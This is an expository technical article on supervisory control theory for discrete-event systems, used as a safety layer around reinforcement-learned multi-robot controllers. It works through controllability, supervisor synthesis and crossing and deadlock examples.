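# Supervisory control theory as a safety layer for learned multi-robot controllers

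## What the supervisor does and what the learned policy does

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for systems that change through events, such as a machine breaking down, a packet arriving or a robot entering a corridor. An engineer describes what the system can do and what it must not do. From these descriptions, an algorithm computes a supervisor, a component that follows events as they happen and blocks some of them while it still can. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, produces a controller by having a program try out actions, collect numerical rewards and gradually shift towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The resulting controller can be very good at a task, but there is no guarantee about what it will avoid. Putting a supervisor around a learned controller for several robots is an attempt to get both good performance and such a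 guarantee. The learned controller chooses what the robots do, within limits computed beforehand.

### Events, states and languages

A discrete-event system stays in one state until an event occurs, then jumps to another. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham find such systems in manufacturing, robotics, road traffic and communication networks. The survey deals with logical models, which keep the order of events but discard their times. A logical model can be used to prove that a second robot never enters a crossing before the first has left it, but not to prove anything about how many seconds either will take.

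Take a delivery robot that drives round a loop. It leaves its bay, collects a parcel, comes to a stop line, goes over a crossing and rolls back into its bay, where somebody takes the parcel. It sometimes breaks down on the crossing. Four states and five events are enough to describe it:

| State before | Event | State after | Can a supervisor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | depart | Route | yes |
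| Route | enter | Crossing | yes |
| Crossing | clear | Bay | no |
| Crossing | fault | Down | no |
| Down | repair | Crossing | no |

The first three columns give most of an automaton, which is a list of five things, (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Qₘ). Q is the set of states and Σ is the set of events. The transition function δ takes a state and an event and returns the next state, as each row of the table does. It is not defined for every pair. No row begins with "Bay" and "enter", because the robot cannot get onto the crossing straight from its bay. Every run begins in the initial state q₀, which is Bay here. Qₘ is the set of marked states, which the modeller chooses because reaching one means a task is complete. Bay is the only marked state here, since a robot back in its bay has no delivery outstanding.

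Following the rows from the initial state gives the sequences of events that the robot could produce: "depart", then "depart, enter", then "depart, enter, fault", and so on. Each finite sequence is a string, and the set of all possible strings, including the empty one, is the language of the automaton. "Enter, depart" is not in this language. The strings that end in a marked state form the marked language. For this robot, they are the completed rounds, which consist of "depart", "enter", any number of fault-and-repair pairs, and "clear", possibly followed by further rounds. An automaton is nonblocking if every string it can generate has some continuation that ends in a marked state. The delivery robot's automaton is nonblocking because even from Down, a repair followed by "clear" brings the robot home, but it would be blocking without the repair row.

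In control theory, the plant is the system being controlled. Here it is an automaton that models everything the uncontrolled robots can do, including collide. The specification, given as a second automaton or a set of states, defines which part of that behaviour is allowed.

The last column of the table divides the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. A fault cannot be prevented, the repair depends on a technician outside the model, and a robot already on the crossing will leave in its own time. This division is a claim about the hardware, and everything later depends on it. If the robot approaches the stop line too fast to brake, "enter" becomes uncontrollable, and the supervisor can keep the robot out of an occupied crossing only by holding it in its bay.

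### A supervisor disables events and cannot force them

According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), engineers around 1980 mostly studied discrete-event systems through simulation and queueing theory, and designed the control logic by hand, through trial and error. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham wanted something closer to ordinary control theory, with a plant, a controller and a systematic way to derive the controller from the plant. They first published a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1982). The journal version, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987), appeared five years later in the third journal they tried. Wonham and colleagues report that computer scientists thought the use of finite automata trivial and control engineers thought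 it irrelevant. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

A supervisor is a function that takes the string of events so far and returns the set of events it enables next. That set must contain every uncontrollable event. In the survey, Ramadge and Wonham define the closed loop, meaning the plant running under the supervisor, by two rules. The empty string belongs to the closed loop. A longer string belongs to it if the string without its last event does, the supervisor enables the last event at that point, and the plant can produce it.

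We can add a second delivery robot with its own bay and the same five events, and let the two share the crossing. The forbidden states, which the plant must never reach, are those with both robots on the crossing, whether running or broken down. The supervisor is itself an automaton and needs only three states (crossing free, robot 1 on it, robot 2 on it), each with a list of disabled events. While robot 1 is on the crossing, the supervisor disables "enter" for robot 2. The event stays disabled if robot 1 breaks down there, because a broken robot still occupies the crossing. When robot 1 clears, the supervisor enables the event again.

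The supervisor cannot make robot 2 go, because it has no command for that. Wonham and colleagues explain that the term "supervisor" was meant to distinguish an agent that disables events from a "controller", which by convention forces them, though they add that the theory can model forcing where an application needs it. When both robots are at their stop lines and the crossing is free, the supervisor enables both "enter" events and does not prioritize either. However long the robots wait, the supervisor is still working correctly. The nonblocking property does not ensure progress either, because it guarantees only that some continuation completes the task, not that the robots will follow it.

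A supervisor could keep both robots safe by disabling every controllable event from the start, but the robots would never leave their bays. To rule this out, the theory requires a maximally permissive supervisor, one that disables no more than the specification and the uncontrollable events make necessary. This matters much more when a learned policy chooses among the enabled events than when the plant runs by itself, because each unnecessary prohibition may remove the choice that would have worked best.

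### What a learned policy is

Reinforcement learning usually models the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process. Like an automaton, this has states and actions, but the result of an action is uncertain. Each possible next state has a probability that depends only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps from now counts for about 5.9.

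A learned policy is a policy obtained by training, and it nearly always earns less reward than the best possible policy, partly because training has to end. Neto's doctoral thesis, *Planning, Learning and Control Under Uncertainty* (2010), reviews the standard methods and their conditions. One family of methods reaches the optimal values if it updates every state infinitely often. No real computation can do this, so in practice it stops when the estimated values have nearly ceased to change. If the largest change in the last sweep was below ε, the estimates lie within 2γε/(1−γ) of the true optimum, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the bound is 1.98, about two hundred times the tolerance. This bound applies when the program has the transition probabilities to compute with, whereas a robot that learns from experience has only the runs it happened to make.

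The other difficulty is inspecting the policy that training produces. For one robot and a hundred locations, a policy can be a table with a hundred rows, which an engineer can read through. Ten robots with a hundred locations each have 10²⁰ joint positions. At that size, people replace the table with a neural network, which has millions of numerical weights and no explicit rule such as "do not enter an occupied crossing". Engineers can test the network in the situations they think of, but its behavior in the others remains unchecked.

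Better training would not remove the problem, because the best policy for a given reward need not be safe. Suppose driving onto the crossing without waiting gains 2 points, the penalty for a collision is 100 points, and one such attempt in a hundred ends in a collision. The expected loss is 1 point, which is less than the gain, so the optimal policy drives on. If the penalty is raised to 1,000 points, the expected loss becomes 10 points and the optimal policy waits. But the engineer has a sub-optimal policy, and whether it waits still depends on how the training went.

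### The division of labour

At each decision, the supervisor gives the policy the controllable events that are currently enabled, and the policy picks one of them or, where the model allows it, waits. Neither component controls when faults and other uncontrollable events occur. In the example with both robots at their stop lines, the policy sends the robot with the more urgent parcel first. Once that robot has entered, the policy no longer has the option of sending the other.

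Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, describe the split in the same way and explain why a Markov decision process alone is not enough. Such a process normally needs no separate class of uncontrollable events, because its transition probabilities already include the chance of a fault. This works because the aim is to perform well on average. A safety requirement must hold in every run, including one in which a fault comes at the worst moment, so the model has to represent uncontrollable events separately.

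Raman and colleagues give an example in which two robots pass items through a buffer that holds one item. Robot 1 must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up, and robot 2, which empties the buffer, can break down at any time. Robot 1 might pick up an item while the buffer is full, expecting robot 2 to empty it soon. This is usually efficient, but if robot 2 breaks down just then, robot 1 will miss its deadline unless robot 2 is repaired quickly. A policy trained on average reward could well take that risk. In their informal account of the solution, the supervisor instead disables the pick-up until the buffer is empty.

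Safety should then depend on the model and the supervisor, not on the quality of the policy, because the policy can pick only events that the supervisor has already enabled. A bad policy can still do other kinds of damage, such as sending the wrong robot first or leaving both in their bays all day, and the supervisor will not prevent this. A wrong model is worse, because if the table lists a robot as able to stop at its line when the real one cannot, the supervisor will disable an event that happens anyway.

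### Earlier attempts to join the two

Learning on top of a discrete-event supervisor goes back at least to the 1990s. In *Learning to Coordinate Controllers*, Huber and Grupen (1997) used reinforcement learning to coordinate ready-made low-level controllers on a four-legged robot, which learned to turn. The supervisor's abstract model made the learning problem smaller, and the supervisor let them impose safety constraints in advance, so the robot could learn online in a single trial with no outside teacher. A paper at a 1999 AAAI symposium presented the same architecture. This work involved only one robot.

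The next work came from Lisbon, where Lima addressed multi-robot systems in *Combining Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems and Reinforcement Learning* (2008), a contribution to a workshop on formal methods for such systems. Neto, Pedro Lima's doctoral student, traces the approach of his thesis to a joint paper from the same year. He aimed to invert planning by having the designer specify which sequences of actions a robot must not try and letting learning find the best behaviour among the rest. For example, a designer could rule out certain sequences from the start for a general-purpose robot learning its way around a new environment. The demonstration was a simulation of a single robot, with one supervisor to stop it heading into walls and another to regulate its interactions with a person.

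Neto also dropped the marked states from his automata, arguing that the reward already expresses the goal. That is reasonable for a learning problem, but the nonblocking property has no meaning without marked states, so whether the robot can still finish its task depends on the reward and the training. Another combination he reviews, by Yamasaki and Ushio from 2003, uses reinforcement learning to construct the supervisor itself, with rewards for enabling and disabling events. This spares the designer some specification work, but it puts learning in the component that was supposed to be safe without it.

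The Lisbon work combined supervisory control and reinforcement learning fourteen years before Raman and colleagues (2022), who believed they were the first to bridge the two. The work on the four-legged robot, if it counts, came a quarter of a century before theirs. Their mistake is understandable because the literature is scattered across robotics workshops, theses and manufacturing. Zielinski (2021), *Flexible Control of Discrete Event Systems using Environment Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, a Brazilian master's dissertation, had also combined the two for a simulated car plant. Such papers continue to appear, including Dony and Yang (2025), *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems*, which pairs a discrete-event supervisory model with a standard learning agent.

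## Modelling the robots and the safety requirement as automata

The delivery robots described so far can wait at a stop line, but many vehicles arrive too fast for that. From here on, the example is two faster robots that share a crossing. Each robot is Away, Approaching or Crossing. The event "start" takes a robot from Away to Approaching, "enter" takes it onto the crossing, and "leave" takes it back to Away. "Start" is controllable because the supervisor can withhold the command. "Enter" is uncontrollable because an approaching robot cannot brake in time, and "leave" is uncontrollable because a robot on the crossing drives off when it is ready. Both robots begin in Away, the only marked state.

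### Choosing the events

An event belongs in the model if it can break the requirement or if the supervisor needs it to act early enough. The model includes "enter" because it can break the requirement. It also includes "start", which does not itself cause a collision, because that is the last moment at which the supervisor can intervene. The model omits steering corrections because they do not affect which robots are on the crossing.

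A robot with several devices is easier to describe in pieces. *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics* (Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues, 2016) builds one small automaton for each capability of a robot. In one of its tasks, follower robots sort themselves into groups around red, green and blue leaders. Six automata describe each robot: one for the button that configures it, one for its role, one for its motion and three for the signals it may receive from the leaders. Commands are controllable events and sensor readings are uncontrollable ones. The motion automaton has one event for the command that begins a movement and another, "moveEnded", that follows after a random time. Separating a command from its physical result is generally useful, and the crossing model does the same with "start" and "enter".

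Lopes and colleagues ran synthesised supervisors on up to 600 physical robots, but without a learned policy. Where the supervisor leaves several movements enabled, the robot picks one at random. Each supervisor covers a single robot, which has no information about the swarm as a whole. A model of one robot has no state for "two robots in the same place", so the crossing needs a model of both robots together.

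### Deciding whether an event is controllable

Whether a movement is controllable depends as much on the equipment around it as on the robot that makes it. In Ramadge and Wonham's example, a cat and a mouse, which could equally be automated vehicles in a factory, move through a maze of one-way doors. A supervisor can close every door but one, so the cat's passage through that door is the only uncontrollable event. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) describes a warehouse robot that obeys traffic lights. A move to the right is controllable where there is a light and uncontrollable where there is none, so the model represents the same movement as two different events.

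For a robot already in motion, the question is whether it can stop in the distance it has left. Suppose it drives at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, and that a time τ passes between the supervisor's decision and the moment the brakes engage. Before it stands still, it travels

vτ + v²/(2a).

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a delay of half a second, needs 1 + 2 = 3 metres to stop. If it reports its approach 2.5 metres before the crossing, "enter" is uncontrollable. Without the delay, it would stop within 2 metres and "enter" would be controllable, so a slow radio link alone can make the event uncontrollable.

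The delay in this formula must be the longest possible, not the average. A wireless link that sometimes loses messages has no longest delay, so a stop command sent over it cannot guarantee that the robot will stop in time. One way round this is to have the robot stop at a line unless it has received permission to go on. A lost message then only delays the robot. The event "enter" becomes controllable, provided the line is far enough from the crossing for the robot to stop before reaching it.

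Labelling "enter" controllable when the robots cannot brake is the dangerous mistake, because the supervisor then relies on disabling an event that happens anyway. Rechecking the model would not reveal the mistake, because the supervised model has no transition for a robot that enters while "enter" is disabled.

Labelling a controllable event uncontrollable makes the system slower. If the robots can brake but "enter" is labelled uncontrollable, the supervisor must hold the second robot in Away while the first approaches, even though the second could safely drive up to the line. If "start" were uncontrollable as well, no supervisor could keep the two robots apart. It is still better to label a doubtful event uncontrollable, because the engineer will discover an over-cautious model during design but may discover an over-optimistic one only after a collision.

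### Combining the robots

The synchronous product turns separate automata into one. Cai and Lopes and colleagues give the same definition. Take two automata A₁ = (Q₁, Σ₁, δ₁, q₀₁, Qₘ₁) and A₂ = (Q₂, Σ₂, δ₂, q₀₂, Qₘ₂). Their product, written A₁ ∥ A₂, has the pairs in Q₁ × Q₂ as states and Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ as events. It begins in (q₀₁, q₀₂), and a pair is marked if both of its parts are. What an event σ does in the state (q₁, q₂) depends on which automaton it belongs to:

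- If σ belongs to both automata, it can occur only when both can execute it, and the next state is (δ₁(q₁, σ), δ₂(q₂, σ)).
- If σ belongs only to A₁, it can occur whenever A₁ can execute it, and the next state is (δ₁(q₁, σ), q₂).
- If σ belongs only to A₂, the next state is (q₁, δ₂(q₂, σ)) under the corresponding condition.

In every other case the event is undefined in that state.

The two robots at the crossing share no events once we number them, so that robot 1 has "start₁", "enter₁" and "leave₁" and robot 2 has its own three. The product has 3 × 3 = 9 states. Each cell of this table lists the events that can come next:

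| | Robot 2 Away | Robot 2 Approaching | Robot 2 Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 Away** | start₁, start₂ | start₁, enter₂ | start₁, leave₂ |
| **Robot 1 Approaching** | enter₁, start₂ | enter₁, enter₂ | enter₁, leave₂ |
| **Robot 1 Crossing** | leave₁, start₂ | leave₁, enter₂ | leave₁, leave₂ (forbidden state) |

An event of robot 1 moves the system down the table, or from the bottom row back to the top. An event of robot 2 moves it to the right, or from the last column back to the first. Ramadge and Wonham use almost the same model for two users of a single resource, with the states Idle, Request and Use. The product has no transition for two simultaneous events, so if both robots enter at once, the model represents this as one entry followed by the other. Either order ends in the bottom right cell.

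That cell is an ordinary state of the plant that either robot can leave as if no collision had happened. Real robots would probably not leave so easily, but the inaccuracy is harmless here because the supervisor's task is to keep the system out of that state.

Shared events are useful when robots have to act together, as in a parcel handover, which needs one robot ready to give and another ready to take. They can also leave the robots stuck. Cai shows that the product of two nonblocking automata can be blocking when the automata require two shared events in different orders. If one robot must hand over a parcel before the two exchange batteries, and the other must exchange batteries first, neither event can occur.

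### Writing down what must not happen

The crossing requirement forbids a single state, (Crossing, Crossing). We turn it into a specification automaton by copying the plant and deleting that state along with the transitions into and out of it. Cai calls any specification made by deleting states or transitions from the plant a state-based specification.

Deleting a transition from the specification does not stop a robot from taking it if the event is uncontrollable. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) has an example in which a robot can move from one location into a danger state through an uncontrollable event. The first specification leaves that event out, so no supervisor can enforce that specification. The crossing has the same problem. Deleting (Crossing, Crossing) removes "enter₂" from the state in which robot 1 is on the crossing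 and robot 2 is approaching, but robot 2 will enter anyway. The specification correctly states what the engineer wants, and the synthesis algorithm must find the part of it that a supervisor can enforce.

Some requirements depend on how the robot reached its present state. In Cai's warehouse, a robot can drive to the drop-off point by way of the shelves or straight through an open area. Suppose it must visit the shelves first. Both routes cross the same open area just before the drop-off, so a list of forbidden plant states cannot distinguish a robot that has visited the shelves from one that has skipped them. The specification is therefore a second automaton with two states, "not yet visited" and "visited". Its product with the plant splits the open area into two states, one for each history, so the supervisor can treat them differently.

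The crossing requirement also fits this form. Its specification automaton can reuse the three states of the delivery robots' supervisor, with only the two "enter" and the two "leave" events. The specification automaton adds no information here, because the plant state already shows which robot is on the crossing.

Drawing such automata by hand becomes laborious for long requirements. *Supervision of Discrete Event Systems Based on Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lacerda, 2013) derives the supervisor from a formula the designer writes in linear temporal logic, a notation that describes sequences using operators such as "always" and "until". For the crossing, the formula would state that the two robots are never both Crossing.

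### From action sequences to a violation state

Raman and colleagues give two constructions that start from sequences of actions, one for a designer who knows which sequences are safe and one for a designer who knows which are unsafe. In both, the supervisor tracks an automaton's state as the robot acts and disables any controllable action that would move the automaton into a violation state, sₐ.

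For safe sequences, the designer draws an automaton of what the robot may do. The construction adds the state sₐ and makes every action left undefined in the drawing lead there. From sₐ, every action leads back to sₐ, so a violation is permanent. For example, a robot collects three items and may accidentally drop the first while carrying all three. It must unload the items in a fixed order, so after the drop it must immediately put down the other two and pick up all three again in sequence. The drawing allows exactly one action at each step of this recovery, and any other action leads to sₐ.

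For unsafe sequences, the designer supplies an automaton in which the strings to avoid lead to marked states. These marked states serve as sₐ. Here the construction sends every undefined action back to the initial state, on the assumption that such an action interrupts the dangerous sequence. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that this use of marking reverses the convention in supervisory control, where marked states are normally those in which a task is complete. An engineer who passes such an automaton to standard synthesis software without changing the marking would be requesting a supervisor that keeps the violation reachable.

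Omissions have different effects in the two constructions. If the designer leaves a harmless controllable action out of the safe sequences, the supervisor disables it, and somebody will probably notice that the robot never does it. If the omitted action is uncontrollable, the controllability check fails before training begins. But if the designer leaves a sequence out of the unsafe sequences, the supervisor allows it without any such warning.

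### A forbidden pattern inside a longer sequence

The rule that sends undefined actions back to the start can cause such an omission even when the designer has listed the right pattern. Let a stand for "load a crate" and b for "turn sharply", and suppose a robot must not turn sharply right after loading two crates in a row, so the forbidden pattern is aab. An automaton for this pattern needs a starting state 0, a state 1 for "a has just occurred", a state 2 for "aa has just occurred" and the violation state.

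| State | On a, simple rule | On a, repaired | On b, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | violation |

If the robot loads three crates and then turns, it produces the string aaab. Under the simple rule, the first two crates take the automaton to state 2. The third does not continue the pattern, so the automaton returns to state 0, and the turn leaves it there. The supervisor therefore never disables the turn, even though the last three events are aab and the robot is carrying more than the designer had in mind.

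The repair changes one entry so that the automaton stays in state 2 after aaa, because the last two events are still aa. The following b then leads to the violation state. In general, the state must represent the longest suffix of the events so far that is also the beginning of a forbidden string. When a new event arrives, we append it to the string for the current state and drop events from the front until what remains is the beginning of a forbidden string or nothing is left. We can ignore the rest of the history because the current state already includes any part that could still matter.

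In Raman and colleagues' example of unsafe sequences, a robot must not make a U-turn, which they define as two consecutive left turns or two consecutive right turns, ll or rr. They count lrr among the unsafe strings. If a designer enters only the patterns ll and rr, the simple rule misses lrr, because after l, the first r sends the automaton back to the start, and the automaton then treats the second r as the first right turn. The construction is sound if the automaton supplied to it already recognises every string that ends in a U-turn, but not if the designer supplies only the two patterns.

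Computer scientists have studied the general problem in terms of words. In *Minimal Forbidden Words and Factor Automata*, Crochemore, Mignosi and Restivo construct an automaton that accepts exactly the words avoiding a given finite set, where no forbidden word contains another. This condition loses no generality, because a word that avoids aab also avoids every longer word containing it. According to Fici's *Minimal Forbidden Words and Applications*, an algorithm can compute the automaton from a tree of the forbidden words in linear time, so there is little reason to work out its transitions by hand.

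An event that has no bearing on the requirement must leave the automaton's state unchanged, which is drawn as an arrow from each state to itself. Otherwise, with several robots, the automaton can miss a violation even if it follows the longest-suffix rule. Suppose it forbids the strings "enter₁, enter₂" and "enter₂, enter₁" at the crossing. If robot 2 starts after robot 1 has entered, the string becomes "enter₁, start₂, enter₂". The two entries are no longer adjacent, so an automaton that returns to its initial state on "start₂" misses the collision. Raman and colleagues correctly let picking up and dropping items leave the state unchanged in their U-turn automaton, since a robot that turns left, picks something up and turns left again has still made a U-turn.

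The synchronous product adds these arrows automatically if the specification's event set omits the irrelevant events, which is why the three-state specification for the crossing above contains no "start" events. When a requirement can take both forms, they are also worth comparing. Every sequence that brings the plant to (Crossing, Crossing) should bring the sequence automaton to its violation state, and a program can check this by exploring the product of the plant and the sequence automaton.

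### How fine the states should be

The Approaching state covers both a robot that has just set off and one that is about to roll onto the crossing, so the model has to treat both as unable to stop. We can split Approaching into Far, where the robot can still stop before the crossing, and Near, where it cannot. A new event, "commit", takes the robot from Far to Near. This event is controllable because the robot can stop before the point where it occurs. With the braking figures above, this point must be at least 3 metres before the crossing. The second robot can now drive up to this point while the first is still crossing, instead of waiting in Away.

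This extra freedom enlarges the product from 9 states to 16. For ten robots, it grows from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Some methods avoid the full product. For example, *Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (2026) uses template automata for groups of identical drones. The robot also needs a sensor that reliably detects the new boundary, because the supervisor can't respond to a crossing that isn't reported to it.

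A model can be too coarse for any supervisor to make it safe. Robots in Cai's warehouse must not enter the human workers' station next to the shelves. One route to it has a traffic light before the shelves, and the other has a light after them. Cai therefore divides the shelf area into two states, one for each route. Merging them would give the model a path that the warehouse doesn't have, from the robots' station through the shelves to the workers, with no light along it where a supervisor could stop a robot.

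### What these automata leave out

A finite automaton cannot count without limit. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a machine that may never take more parts from a buffer than others have put in. If the buffer is unlimited, this rule needs a separate state for every possible number of parts. Real buffers have limited capacity, so a finite automaton is enough in practice, though it may be large. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) describes extended automata as a later addition to the theory. They include variables, so the designer can write a condition on the number of parts instead of drawing a state for each number.

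These automata also do not include probabilities. A fault is either possible or impossible, so one that occurs once in ten years restricts the supervisor as much as one that occurs every day. Removing the rare fault from the model makes the supervisor more permissive, but the guarantee then no longer covers that fault. A requirement such as "fewer than one collision in a million crossings" needs a probabilistic model.

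These automata represent time only as a count of events. They can express the five-step delivery deadline of Raman and colleagues because it counts the robot's actions. To express the same deadline in seconds, designers must add the tick of a clock as an event, which requires extra states to count the ticks.

The automata have to represent distances between robots using grid cells. Suppose two robots must stay at least half a metre apart and the model divides the floor into squares with sides of one metre. Forbidding two robots in the same square is not enough, because robots in neighbouring squares can be almost touching. Forbidding neighbouring squares as well makes the model safe, but it also rules out some positions in which the robots are nearly two metres apart.

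## Computing the supervisor

No supervisor can enforce the crossing specification as written, because an approaching robot will enter even when the crossing is occupied. Supervisory control theory provides a test for such problems and an algorithm that computes the largest part of a specification that a supervisor can enforce.

### The controllability theorem

Let L be the plant's language and K the set of strings that the closed loop should produce. The plant produces a string one event at a time, so a supervisor that allows the string must also allow all its prefixes. The prefix closure of K, written K̄, contains every prefix of every string in K, including the string itself. If K contains only "start₁, enter₁, leave₁", then K̄ consists of that string, "start₁, enter₁", "start₁" and the empty string.

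The central theorem comes from the 1987 paper by Ramadge and Wonham. For any nonempty K within L, a supervisor whose closed loop is exactly K̄ exists if and only if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

Here Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, and K̄Σᵤ is the set of strings we get by appending one uncontrollable event to a string in K̄. In words, if the plant can follow a string in K̄ with an uncontrollable event, the longer string must also be in K̄. A language with this property is controllable.

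To show that the condition is necessary, suppose a supervisor produces exactly K̄. After any string in K̄, it must leave all uncontrollable events enabled, so any that the plant can execute can also occur in the closed loop, and the extended string is in K̄. To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds. After each string s in K̄, let the supervisor enable every uncontrollable event and each controllable event σ for which sσ is in K̄. By the condition, no uncontrollable event can lead out of K̄, and the supervisor disables every controllable event that would.

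The crossing specification fails the test, and one string is enough to show it. The string "start₁, start₂, enter₁" is in K̄, since only robot 1 is on the crossing at that point. The plant can continue with the uncontrollable event "enter₂", and the longer string is not in K̄.

### The largest enforceable part

When a specification K is not controllable, the engineer needs a smaller one that is. There is always a largest one, because the union of two controllable languages is controllable. Let K₁ and K₂ be controllable languages inside K, and take any string in the prefix closure of their union. This string is a prefix of a string in K₁ or K₂, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event can follow it, the longer string is also in the prefix closure of K₁, because K₁ is controllable, and so it is in the prefix closure of the union.

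The same argument works for any number of languages, so the union of all controllable languages inside K is itself controllable and contains all the others. This union is the supremal controllable sublanguage of K, written K↑. Wonham and Ramadge studied it in a separate 1987 paper, *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*. Because K↑ is unique, all maximally permissive supervisors for the same plant and specification produce the same closed loop, even if the supervisors look different.

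In their survey, Ramadge and Wonham warn that this uniqueness fails in some versions of the theory that include communication delays or simultaneous events. Suppose both robots are waiting at stop lines where they can brake, and the model allows them to enter at the same instant. Enabling either robot alone is safe, but enabling both allows a collision. There are then two safe supervisors, and neither is better than the other. According to Wonham and colleagues, a unique best supervisor may also not exist when the supervisor cannot observe every event.

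### The extra condition for finishing the task

So far, K has said nothing about completed tasks. To include them, let Lₘ be the plant's marked language, and let K be a nonempty set of strings from Lₘ, the completed tasks we want to keep. Ramadge and Wonham state the result for a plant that is itself nonblocking. A nonblocking supervisor that keeps exactly the completed tasks in K exists if and only if K is controllable and

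K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K.

The second condition means that if a string in K begins with a shorter completed task, K must contain that shorter task too. In the delivery robot example, K would violate this condition if it contained only the string for two fault-free rounds. After one round the robot is back in its bay, which is a marked state. A supervisor that allows two rounds must also allow the first, and it can disable events but cannot change which plant states are marked. One round therefore counts as a completed task in the closed loop, although it is not in K. A specification made by deleting states from the plant always meets this condition as long as the remaining states keep their marking.

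### The algorithm

For finite automata, a program can compute K↑ by deleting states. It starts from the product of the plant and the specification and proceeds as follows:

1. Delete the forbidden states. Lopes and colleagues also delete what they call bad states, where the plant can execute an uncontrollable event that the specification does not allow.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state. Repeat this until there are no more such states.
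3. Delete every state from which the remaining transitions no longer lead to a marked state, and every state that the initial state no longer leads to.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The supervisor keeps track of the current state. It enables all uncontrollable events and exactly those controllable events that lead to a surviving state.

The procedure has to stop, because each round deletes at least one state and there are finitely many. It also deletes only states that no correct supervisor could let the robots reach. A state is deleted only if it is forbidden, if an uncontrollable event could take the system from there to an already deleted state, if the task can no longer be completed from there, or if the robots can no longer get there.

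Step 4 is necessary because deleting one state can create a reason to delete another. In a four-state example from Lopes and colleagues, the fourth state has no path to the marked state, so step 3 deletes it. An uncontrollable event leads from the third state to the fourth, so the third must also be deleted, even though it had its own path to the marked state. Only controllable events lead into the third state, and the deletions end there.

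### The crossing, worked through

The crossing has nine states. This table shows what happens to each when "start" is controllable and "enter" is not:

| | Robot 2 Away | Robot 2 Approaching | Robot 2 Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 Away** | stays | stays | stays |
| **Robot 1 Approaching** | stays | deleted in the second backward step | deleted in the first backward step |
| **Robot 1 Crossing** | stays | deleted in the first backward step | forbidden |

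The algorithm first deletes (Crossing, Crossing). An "enter" event, which the supervisor cannot disable, leads there from (Approaching, Crossing) and (Crossing, Approaching), so the algorithm deletes both. An "enter" event also leads to each of them from (Approaching, Approaching), so the algorithm deletes that state too. The only other transitions into the deleted states are "start" events, which the supervisor can disable, so the backward steps end. The five remaining states all still lead to the marked state, (Away, Away), so step 3 deletes nothing.

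The resulting supervisor disables "start" for one robot whenever the other is not Away. It needs only two states of its own, "both Away" and "one robot out". It enables both "start" events in the first state and disables both in the second. Disabling both adds no unnecessary restriction, because the robot that is out cannot start again anyway. Ramadge and Wonham also get a two-state supervisor for their cat and mouse. When either animal leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the other in until the first is back.

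If the robots could brake in time, "enter" would be controllable. The algorithm would then delete only (Crossing, Crossing), because no uncontrollable event would lead there, and eight states would remain. A learned policy could use the three extra states gained from better brakes to save time.

### Why it is not enough to check the next state

A simpler safety layer would block a controllable event only if the next state is forbidden. At the crossing, this layer would never block anything, because only "enter" events lead directly into the forbidden state, and those are uncontrollable. It would let both robots start, and then nothing could prevent the collision.

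Looking further ahead helps, but the engineer has to know how far. A mask with a two-event lookahead would stop robot 2 from starting while robot 1 is on the crossing, but not while robot 1 is still approaching, because the collision is then three events away ("start₂", "enter₁", "enter₂"). Three events are enough for this crossing, but a larger plant may need many more. The backward steps continue for as long as necessary, so the engineer doesn't have to guess how far to look ahead.

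The learning algorithm of Raman and colleagues checks only the next state. This is sound because they assume the specification is controllable, so no uncontrollable action can cause a violation. Giving the algorithm the original crossing specification would produce the useless mask described above. The correct order is to run the controllability test first, compute K↑ if the specification fails, and give the result to the learning algorithm. After synthesis, checking the next state is enough because every remaining state is safe.

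### A deadlock between two cells

Safety rules can get robots stuck. Suppose two robots have to pass through cells A and B, which have room for one robot each. Robot 1 goes through A and then B, robot 2 goes through B and then A, and neither can reverse. All movements are controllable, and the only marked state is the one in which both robots are done.

Each robot has four states, so the product has sixteen. Mutual exclusion forbids the two states with both robots in one cell:

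| | Robot 2 Waiting | Robot 2 in B | Robot 2 in A | Robot 2 Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 Waiting** | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| **Robot 1 in A** | stays | deadlock | forbidden | stays |
| **Robot 1 in B** | stays | forbidden | unreachable | stays |
| **Robot 1 Done** | stays | stays | stays | stays (marked) |

When robot 1 is in A and robot 2 is in B, each robot needs the cell that the other occupies. Either move would lead to a forbidden state, so the supervisor would have to disable both, and the robots would be stuck forever. Step 3 deletes this state because it has no path to the marked state. It also deletes the state with robot 1 in B and robot 2 in A, which the robots could reach only through a forbidden state. Twelve states remain, and in all of them at most one robot is inside the two cells, so the supervisor makes the second robot wait until the first has passed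 through both.

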